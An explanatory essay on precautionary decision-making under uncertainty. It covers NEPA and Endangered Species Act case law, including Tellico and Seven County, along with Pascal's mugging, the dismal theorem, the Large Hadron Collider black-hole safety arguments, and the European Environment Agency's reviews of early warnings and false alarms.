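The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Such actions include approving many private projects. The original act required the statement to list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Agencies usually call a commitment *irreversible* if it uses up something like a mineral deposit, and *irretrievable* if it gives up output for a time, such as the timber that can't grow under a power line.

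NEPA lets an agency choose a more harmful option, even a disastrous one, if it has described the damage honestly and decides that the benefits outweigh it. The impact statement can therefore protect the environment only by influencing a decision that is still open. Sunstein notes that courts have required the statement before any irretrievable commitment.

Early spending on a project can change whether it should go ahead, even if nobody is stubborn about finishing it. Suppose a dam would cost 100, bring benefits of 80 and do environmental damage worth 30. It would lose 50 overall, so nobody should start it. But if the builder has already spent 60 that it can't recover, finishing costs only 40 more and brings a net gain of 10. Anyone doing an honest study at that point would recommend finishing the dam, even though it should not have been started.

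A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 1973, when it required the Atomic Energy Commission to study the effects of its whole programme for developing breeder reactors, long before any commercial reactor was ready. The judges thought that heavy investment in developing a technology would tilt later decisions towards using it. In 1988 another appeals court held that the government could sell oil and gas leases in two Montana forests without an impact statement if it kept the right to forbid all surface activity. If it kept only the right to regulate drilling, selling the lease was already an irretrievable commitment. The court's test was whether the government could still refuse, and an economist would apply the same test to an option.

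A study can also come too early. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to prepare an impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, because nobody had proposed a plan for the whole region. Without a plan, officials couldn't predict how much mining there would be or what resources it would commit. Agencies therefore have to study a project after it is definite enough to analyse but before they lose the power to refuse it, and that period may be short for a fast-moving technology.

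### How the duty has changed since 2023

In 2023 Congress kept the duty to list irreversible commitments of resources but narrowed it. Agencies now have to list only commitments of "Federal resources", according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* as it stood in March 2026. If a federal permit lets a company destroy a privately owned wetland, the agency may no longer have to list the wetland under this heading, though it must still describe reasonably foreseeable environmental effects.

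The 2023 amendments also require agencies to analyse any environmental harm from *not* going ahead. This is a sensible correction, since refusing a project can cause permanent losses too. Congress set a normal limit of 150 pages and two years for each statement. The deadline reduces the harm from waiting, but it leaves agencies too little time to learn some things, such as whether a chemical causes cancer after twenty years.

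A larger change came from the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the statement hadn't fully examined the extra drilling in the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

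The Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0, though three justices agreed only with the result. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the other five, held that an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. Courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. An inadequate statement doesn't necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study.

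Kavanaugh mainly argued that lawsuits had become a way to delay projects, including wind and solar farms, and that frightened agencies had responded by writing ever longer studies. These are real drawbacks of waiting. But the ruling is hard to reconcile with the breeder reactor case. A railway makes new oil wells more profitable, and whoever later decides on the wells will treat the railway as given. The railway board answered that other authorities would have to approve any drilling. That answer is good only if those authorities are still able and willing to refuse once the railway is built.

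The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, has also withdrawn all its detailed regulations telling every agency how to apply NEPA. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) announced the change, which took effect in April 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a decentralised system in which each agency mainly follows its own procedures.

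On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which cuts the time for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The law changes four environmental statutes, including the Endangered Species Act, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, report that some clean energy and fossil fuel advocates supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster.

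With the shorter deadline, opponents may sue early enough to reach a judge before construction starts, when stopping the project costs little. But if evidence of serious harm appears in the second year, it may be too late for them to challenge the approval, even if most of the damage is still avoidable.

### Keeping alternatives open for endangered species

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 goes further than NEPA because it can forbid a project. Under section 7, a federal agency must ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The agency consults government biologists, who assess the project. If they find jeopardy, they suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives" where any exist.

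Once consultation starts, Section 7(d), which Congress added in 1978, bars both the agency and the company seeking its permit from making any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that would foreclose such alternatives. They can carry on with other work. For example, a highway department could probably keep surveying several routes, but couldn't pour concrete on one of them if that ruled out a detour around a nesting site.

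This rule is unusually close to the economists' model. It applies for a limited time, while someone is gathering information that could change the decision, and it forbids only the steps that would make that information useless. It also requires little evidence, since the consultation exists to find out whether the project is dangerous. This lower standard is reasonable because a short pause burdens a project much less than a permanent refusal.

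The final decision requires more. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on restrictions that would have protected North Atlantic right whales from lobster-fishing gear. Fewer than 400 of the whales were left. Where the data were uncertain, the National Marine Fisheries Service had chosen pessimistic assumptions because it believed the law required it to give the species the benefit of the doubt. The judges held instead that the act is concerned with *likely* effects, and that the agency couldn't rely on worst-case assumptions to find that the fishery would jeopardise the whales. Estimating effects without a deliberate bias avoids counting the severity of the harm twice. But on the court's reading, the act leaves regulators little room to act on a 30% chance of extinction, which would often justify action under the threshold rule.

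### The Tellico Dam

Congress wrote section 7(d) after a dispute over a dam on the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, started building the dam in 1967. Opponents first sued under NEPA, and in 1972 Judge McCree, writing for an appeals court, upheld an order that stopped the work until TVA filed an impact statement.

The order was still in force in August 1973, when the biologist David Etnier found a small, previously unknown fish in the river, the snail darter. The delay had given people time to learn something important that they hadn't known to look for. But NEPA could only delay the dam, and once TVA had produced an adequate statement, a judge lifted the order and construction resumed.

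The government listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975, and TVA kept building the dam. By the time *TVA v. Hill* reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the dam was nearly finished and the project had cost over $100 million. A lower court had estimated that stopping it would waste about $53 million. The justices voted six to three to stop it anyway. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had intended to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges had no authority to weigh the fish against the money.

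The case has little to do with weak evidence, although people sometimes treat it as a triumph of precaution. The courts had found that the reservoir would destroy the fish's critical habitat, and the argument in the Supreme Court was about whether that mattered enough to abandon an expensive dam. Burger read the act as making L, the loss in the threshold, so large that no gain could outweigh it, but he didn't lower the standard of proof for showing that the loss would happen.

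Congress responded within months by adding section 7(d) and creating a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could exempt a project whose benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. Under the rules that followed, an applicant who has made a commitment that section 7(d) forbids can't get an exemption. This removes the incentive to build quickly and then argue that stopping would be wasteful.

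The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, observed that although the project was 95% complete, its total benefits didn't justify the cost of finishing it. Sunk costs can be a valid argument for finishing a project, since only the remaining cost counts, but that argument failed here. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway in a spending bill, and TVA filled the reservoir.

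The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and later found more populations elsewhere, and the government took the species off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 a team including the Yale biologist Thomas Near concluded that the snail darter wasn't a separate species but a population of a known one. The judges in 1978 couldn't have known any of this, but the case shows that even a well-supported forecast of an irreversible loss can be wrong, both about whether the loss will happen and about what people would lose.

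### Stopping a project while a court decides

Lawsuits take years, and a developer could finish a project before losing the case. Judges can prevent this with a *preliminary injunction*, an order that stops someone from acting until the court has decided. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for granting one. Let P be the probability that the person asking for the order will win at trial. The judge should grant it if

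P × (harm from wrongly refusing it) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting it)

This is the same threshold rule as before. Suppose the project in the running example is illegal only if it is harmful, and the trial will show whether it is harmful. Wrongly refusing the injunction leads to a net loss of 50, because the project yields 10 and then loses 60. Wrongly granting it forgoes only the 10 from the first period. The judge should stop the project if P is above 10/60, or 17%, which is also the threshold for someone who can wait and learn.

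The Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Anyone asking for a preliminary injunction must show that:

- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardships favours them
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The dispute was about naval exercises off southern California, in which ships used sonar to hunt for submarines. Environmental groups said that the noise injured whales and that the Navy should have prepared a full impact statement first. The lower courts had restricted the exercises, relying on a rule that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiffs had a strong case. Chief Justice Roberts held that this rule was too lenient and that irreparable harm must be likely.

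He didn't attach a percentage to "likely". If it means more than 50%, the test can give the wrong answer by Posner's formula. In the running example, at a 30% probability of harm, refusing the injunction loses 8 on average. But almost any plaintiff can point to a possible harm, and judges have little time to examine the evidence at this stage. A firm minimum may prevent many mistaken injunctions, even if it excludes some good ones.

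The facts of *Winter* are a poor test of the minimum. The Navy said that in 40 years of training there, nobody had documented a sonar injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the Navy itself had predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals, including 564 in the category that covers possible physical injury. Roberts found that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh even a proven irreparable harm, so the challenged restrictions would have been lifted anyway.

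He also remarked that this was not a new type of activity with completely unknown effects. A judge might therefore be more willing to stop something that nobody has tried before, although the plaintiff would still have to show that harm is likely. Appeals courts have since disagreed over how much a very serious harm can make up for a weaker legal case. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still allows some trade-off, but only if irreparable harm is likely.

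Sunstein reads the concern with irreparable harm as an implicit understanding of option value. When a judge freezes the situation, the delay costs someone money, but the court can still choose either outcome after learning more. Federal rules normally require plaintiffs to post a bond to compensate a defendant who was wrongly stopped. In environmental cases, judges often set the bond very low, which leaves the developer or the public to bear most of the cost of waiting.

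His reading fits some cases better than others. In a NEPA case, the injunction gives the agency time to study the environment, so it may well learn whether the project is harmful. Many other trials determine only whether a project is legal, and a legal project can still do permanent damage. Lawyers also call some temporary harms irreparable, such as the loss of free speech that Defense Distributed claimed. This use is closer to Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, the loss of something irreplaceable.

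### The failure of the worst-case rule

All these devices work best when someone can find the missing information in time. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations to deal with cases where no one can. An agency that lacked important information had to obtain it, unless doing so was impossible or far too expensive. If it was, an agency that wanted to proceed had to include a *worst-case analysis* in its impact statement and indicate how probable the worst case was.

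Some of the results were sensible. In 1983 an appeals court considered a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the government to analyse what would happen if one spilled its entire cargo there. Such an accident was improbable, but experts could describe how it might happen and estimate the damage. The same year, another appeals court required the Bureau of Land Management to analyse whether spraying herbicides in Oregon might cause cancer, although the bureau believed the doses were safe.

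The regulation's flaw was that it required no minimum of evidence. Any worst case can be made worse by adding another misfortune, so an agency could never be sure it had gone far enough, and opponents could sue over a worse scenario it had left out. The less anyone knew about a risk, the more room there was for frightening scenarios. Agencies also had to indicate a probability precisely when they lacked the information to estimate one, and an enormous L with an invented *p* doesn't help anyone decide whether a risk is above the threshold.

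The council replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies now had to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the foreseeable effects using generally accepted scientific methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as credible science supported the analysis and it was "not based on pure conjecture". Agencies therefore still had to analyse the supertanker case, but were no longer under pressure to invent a worse one. The European judges in Pfizer's case later excluded conjecture in much the same way.

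The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service expected the resort to reduce the local mule deer herd by about 15%, while state officials feared a loss of up to half. An appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis because the effect on the deer was uncertain. The justices unanimously held that NEPA itself had never required such an analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for replacing its rule. They noted the Council's concern that the old rule exaggerated highly speculative harms and distracted agencies from more likely ones.

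The improved rule is now gone too. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the withdrawal of all its NEPA regulations, including the part that covered low-probability catastrophes. Agencies can keep a similar duty in their own procedures. If they don't, they must decide for themselves whether an unlikely disaster is "reasonably foreseeable", and after *Seven County* a court will probably accept any reasonable answer.

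## Judging worst cases that cannot be tested directly

The American worst-case rule failed because opponents could always add another misfortune, and the threshold rule has a similar weakness. A large enough L pushes the threshold, G/(G + L), below any probability greater than zero, so under the rule a critic can justify refusal without evidence by claiming a large enough loss. In the running example, G is 40. If a critic's story about the project has one chance in a trillion of being true and the critic puts the loss at 50 trillion, the rule favours refusal.

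### A catastrophe on each side

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to this kind of reasoning in 2002, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) recount in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. He found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a description of the harm, a statement of how much people must know about its cause, and a remedy. In the version he called the *catastrophe principle*, the harm is catastrophic and people need to know only that it is possible.

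The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in much the same way that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. His critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only out of caution. Manson likewise pointed out that a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Strict limits on carbon emissions might prevent a climate disaster, but one can also imagine them causing a depression that ends in nuclear war. The catastrophe principle would then both require the limits and forbid them.

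This objection works only against threats that are merely possible. If scientists have evidence for the climate disaster and nobody has any for the path to nuclear war, the two don't cancel out. Most defenders of precaution therefore require some evidence, but Turner and Hartzell think this creates a *threshold problem*. It is unclear how much evidence makes a threat genuine, and a very demanding standard would stop the principle from applying when scientists are uncertain, which is when its supporters want to use it.

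Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option is harder to answer, because he already assumes that a threat must be at least minimally plausible scientifically to count. The side effects of precautions are often plausible enough. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and substitutes for asbestos have their own dangers.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall thinks Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Randall replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. He is probably right, but a regulator can only find out which danger is greater by examining both, which is what Sunstein wanted regulators to do.

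### Tiny chances of unlimited loss

Examining both sides may not help if one of the losses is vast. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, and Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2009. In it, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a large reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more, on average, than the wallet, and he could do the same with a threatened harm.

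*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a big enough possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. It considers the objection that this would prohibit almost anything, and answers that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim there are far from tiny. This is a good answer only if those probabilities have some support, since anyone can make up a high probability as easily as huge stakes.

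A more general defence is to treat larger promises as less likely to be kept. If the mugger multiplies the reward by a thousand, and Pascal then thinks he is at least a thousand times less likely to deliver it, the expected value of the offer does not rise. That seems sensible in the mugger's case, but nobody has shown that the probability should always fall fast enough.

Another defence is to ignore all probabilities below some limit. But if a regulator ignores every risk below one in a million, a thousand projects just under the limit could together create a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

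The mugger is fictional, but the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in 2009 with fairly standard economic models. His *dismal theorem* implies that, under certain assumptions, there is no limit to what society should give up today to guarantee people a little extra consumption in the future.

As a simplified example, suppose that climate change could cut consumption to a tenth of its present level, or to a hundredth, a thousandth and so on, and that each step is ten times less likely than the one before. If γ, the number that describes attitudes to risk, is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much at each step as at the one before. Each step therefore adds ten times as much as the previous one to the average value of an extra dollar, and the total grows without limit. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly.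 If they fell faster and faster, the total could be finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that, besides a fat tail, the theorem requires the value of an extra dollar to rise fast enough, and without limit, as people approach complete destitution. In the simplified example, if γ is 0.5, each step adds only about a third as much as the one before, so the total is finite. Nordhaus also thought that anyone who accepted the theorem would live in constant dread, since people can imagine any number of other disasters. Weitzman recognised that nobody can spend an infinite amount, and he capped the loss. The recommended spending then depended heavily on the cap he chose.

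Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the average may still depend mostly on extreme outcomes for which there are hardly any data. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the resulting dilemma for cost-benefit analysts. They ignore what may matter most if they leave such outcomes out, but including them means putting precise numbers on something nobody knows precisely.

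### Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using worst-case reasoning only in some circumstances. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors A, which yields 8 less than B in the first case and only 1 more in the second. In the running example, following it would mean rejecting the project at any probability of harm above zero.

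Gardiner borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and allowed maximin only when:

- decision-makers have no information about probabilities, or have good reason to distrust what they have
- they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The conditions exclude the mugger because the mugger's promises are not realistic, and the running project because its owner cares about the gain of 40.

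Gardiner's conditions leave open how anyone can tell that a threat is realistic without knowing its probability. Hopster therefore applies them when probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Scientists might, for instance, put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%. That range is too wide for precise calculation, but it shows that the threat is realistic. Hopster also insists that a threat must meet the minimum of evidence before its severity can lower the standard any further. He doubts that fears about 5G phone networks meet it, so the size of the feared harm to health is irrelevant. He accepts that the boundary may be vague, but thinks there are clear cases on both sides.

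The philosopher Daniel Steel makes a different criticism, that Gardiner's conditions select the easy cases. Almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe. The conditions give little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might not work.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a way to handle harder cases, which is to give worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. A decider starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a number smaller than its probability, such as the probability squared. At a 30% probability of harm, the worst outcome of the running project is −50, and there is a 70% chance of doing 90 better. The project is then worth

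−50 + 0.7² × 90 = −5.9

The ordinary average is 13, so a risk-neutral decision-maker would accept the project that this one refuses. The one-off threshold falls from 44% to about 25%, whereas maximin would lower it to zero.

Buchak argues that people choosing for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her method still considers the downsides of precaution, but it doesn't solve Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny chance of a large enough loss can dominate a decision. Squaring the probability of avoiding a one-in-a-billion disaster about doubles the weight given to the disaster, so a large enough loss would still dominate.

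### Steel's consistency test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel argues that requiring a minimum of evidence can't prevent paralysis alone, because the harm a precaution causes may also meet that minimum. He adds a requirement of *consistency*, which is that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. If several precautions pass, his *efficiency* requirement is to choose the cheaper ones.

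Suppose a government restricts any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel thinks climate change meets this condition, since many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He sees little reason to expect an economic catastrophe from a carbon tax, which is estimated to cost between 1% and 3.5% of world output by 2050, so the rule wouldn't block the tax. He also mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the precautionary principle can't justify if every version of it that supports a pre-emptive war also counts against that war.

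This is an improvement because it forces people to examine their own remedy as strictly as the danger. But Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times: when scientists assess it, when governments choose a general approach to regulation, and when regulators choose a rule for the case. Boyer's 2019 review praises the book's argument but notes that it does not provide a ready-to-use rule.

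The consistency test also gives no answer when both the activity and the precaution could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Decision-makers then have to estimate how likely and how severe each catastrophe is, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The test can also be too easy to pass if people define the harm narrowly. Someone who counts only the loss of species could ban a pesticide without asking whether the ban would cause a famine.

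### Unobservable disasters and untestable claims

All these replies depend on distinguishing realistic threats from fantasies. A disaster that nobody can observe before it happens may still follow from claims that scientists can test now. Yet people often judge a threat by whether anyone has observed the harm, and dismiss a predicted catastrophe as unfalsifiable if nobody has. Critics make the same charge against predictions of AI doom.

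Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from its measured position and speed, and check their methods against thousands of objects that missed the Earth. Similarly, glaciologists can't observe the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet in advance, but they can compare their models with how fast the ice is melting.

A claim is untestable in a more damaging sense if its supporters would be equally confident whatever anyone found. Suppose someone says a new machine will end the world by an unknown process that gives no warning. Neither a year without trouble nor any experiment would count against this. The claim might still be true, but nobody has more reason to believe it than to believe that switching the machine off will end the world.

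Scientists can also judge a threat without testing it directly. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether the hypothesis behind it is coherent, precise and simple, whether it explains anything, and whether there are precedents or close analogies. He stresses that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. These questions therefore help scientists decide whether a threat's probability is worth estimating, but they don't show how high it is.

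### A five-step check

A decision-maker who faces a worst case that nobody can test directly should take these steps:

1. **Name the mechanism.** Describe how the activity would lead to the harm, one link at a time. "Something could go wrong" is not a mechanism.
2. **Check it against known facts.** If the mechanism worked, it would probably have had effects elsewhere. Find out whether those effects exist.
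3. **Derive earlier signs.** Work out what people should see before the disaster, such as smaller accidents of the same kind. If there would be no signs, the other evidence has to be better.
4. **Look for an equally supported opposite catastrophe.** Ask whether the precaution could cause a comparable disaster, and apply the same standard of evidence to both.
5. **State what would lower the estimate.** Supporters of precaution should do this before the results arrive. Opponents should say what would raise theirs.

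A threat that fails the first step doesn't justify special precautions, however terrible it would be. The decider can usually also set aside a threat whose mechanism contradicts well-established facts. A threat that passes all the steps may still be unlikely, but the decider then has enough information to start estimating *p* and L.

The fourth step deals with trivial cases. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider whether worrying about tiny risks would prohibit even dropping a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the expected losses balance. The same answer works against Pascal's mugger if he is no more credible than an imaginary rival who rewards people for keeping their wallets. It doesn't work if only one of the choices has a plausible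 mechanism for causing disaster.

### The collider and the black hole

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth.

In some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances, so particle collisions in a collider might produce tiny black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by giving off *Hawking radiation*, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed from a black hole. In 2001 two physicists suggested using colliders to test his prediction, and critics began to ask what would happen if it was wrong. A black hole could cause a disaster only if it were stable, slow enough for the Earth to capture, and able to grow quickly.

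The Earth's survival is evidence that particle experiments won't create dangerous black holes. Particles from space, called *cosmic rays*, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with much more energy than any human experiment can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the damage should be visible by now.

This argument has a gap, however. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so its products could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which Ord and colleagues describe as three successive arguments:

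- Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay rapidly.
- If they are stable after all, those from cosmic rays could have left the Earth unharmed only by losing their electric charge, because matter slows charged objects down. Known physics suggests that stable black holes could not lose it.
- If they are both stable and neutral, dense stars called white dwarfs and neutron stars should have captured them. Black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed these stars long ago, but astronomers observe very old ones.

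Giddings and Mangano also calculated that if gravity changes only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet.

The old stars are the best evidence here, because if the disaster were possible, it would already have happened to them. Warning signs at the collider would have been less reliable, since a stable, neutral black hole might leave the detector unnoticed. The fourth step didn't help CERN, because nobody had described an equally plausible way for the Earth to be destroyed if the machine stayed off.

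Critics could also change the mechanism after each reply. In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga proposed that black holes might evaporate slowly and still be dangerous, and *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) answered that his scenario was inconsistent. Critics can legitimately propose a new mechanism, but it has to pass the same checks, and a long series of failed mechanisms is not evidence for the next one.

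More powerful machines need a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the work for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy. They studied the effects of stable black holes on white dwarfs and neutron stars, and ruled out the production of electrically charged stable black holes.

Two opponents of the collider, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii in 2008, partly under the National Environmental Policy Act. The judge dismissed the case because American help with a European machine didn't amount to a major federal action. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, calling the feared harm speculative. The European Court of Human Rights refused in 2008 to order an emergency halt.

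Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made the most useful ruling in 2010, when it rejected a complaint by a woman who wanted the German government to oppose the experiments. The judges held that a complainant must explain coherently how a supposed harm could happen, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. A general distrust of physical laws was not enough, because otherwise people could stop any research project by warning about it. The judges in effect required the first step of the procedure. None of these courts decided whether CERN's physics was right.

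### When the safety argument may be wrong

The physicists' case was strong, but Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with it. They pointed out that when a report calculates a very low risk, it gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full risk is

(risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, a hundred times the risk in the report. In a world of 6.5 billion people, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 650, without counting future generations. Ord and colleagues' own example uses 1 in 1,000 for both chances and gives a total risk of just over one in a million.

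Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts can also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

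Physicists had already made such a mistake in the safety case for an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. They relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

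The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that nobody had justified a higher one either. The best starting point is probably the risk a well-informed person would assign without the safety argument, which here depends on how plausible they find stable black holes.

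Once the main risk is a flaw in the argument, lowering the calculated probability further makes little difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Reducing the stated risk in the example from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the total, which stays at about one in ten million. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't show which estimate was right, because disaster was very unlikely on either one.

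Independent arguments are more useful. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Having three arguments strengthens Giddings and Mangano's case in this way, though probably by less than multiplying the chances would imply, because the arguments share some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a "red team" to attack the assessment.

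The same formula can lower an alarming estimate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if an argument is sound and 0.01% if it is flawed, and there is a 50% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 5%. Some philosophers find it odd that doubts about the evidence should make people less cautious. Hopster replies that whether they should depends on what is in doubt. If engineers expect the North Sea to rise by at most one metre this century but don't trust their model, they should allow for a larger rise. But if the only evidence that a rise of more than two metres is realistic comes from a model that nobody trusts, they have less reason to build for it.

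## What past warnings and false alarms show

Supporters of early action cite asbestos, and opponents cite health scares that proved unfounded. If acting early had nearly always been right, that would be a reason to trust weak evidence more. But nobody has a reliable figure for how often it was right, and the best-known attempts to learn from the record show why one is hard to get.

### Late lessons from early warnings

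The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes the histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust harmed workers. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, when about 3,000 people a year in Britain were dying from asbestos exposure.

Waiting often produced little new evidence because nobody was doing the research. *Twelve late lessons*, a concluding chapter of a European Environment Agency report, gives the example of mad cow disease, which scientists identified in 1986. The British government at first relied on the assumption that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to test this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

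The chapter also notes that enough was known about PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) and the gases that damage the ozone layer to predict that they would persist and spread. Regulators could have worked out that any problem would take many years to go away, without knowing what it would be. So they can sometimes establish that an effect will last before they have any evidence that it is harmful. Persistence alone doesn't justify a ban, but it is a good reason to start monitoring early.

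The 14 histories can't show how often early warnings are right, because the editors chose only false negatives, cases where the hazard turned out to be real. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but decided that no suitable examples emerged. They acknowledged that the authors were "not without strong views". Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the chemicals that cause it. Someone like Farman knows the subject very well, but may find it hard to judge how convincing the early evidence looked to everyone else.

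### Only four false alarms?

The European Environment Agency tried to fill this gap in a second volume in 2013. In that volume's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms.

To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. The authorities must have suspected a risk and imposed measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The 88 cases in their list divide as follows:

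| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The authorities never regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

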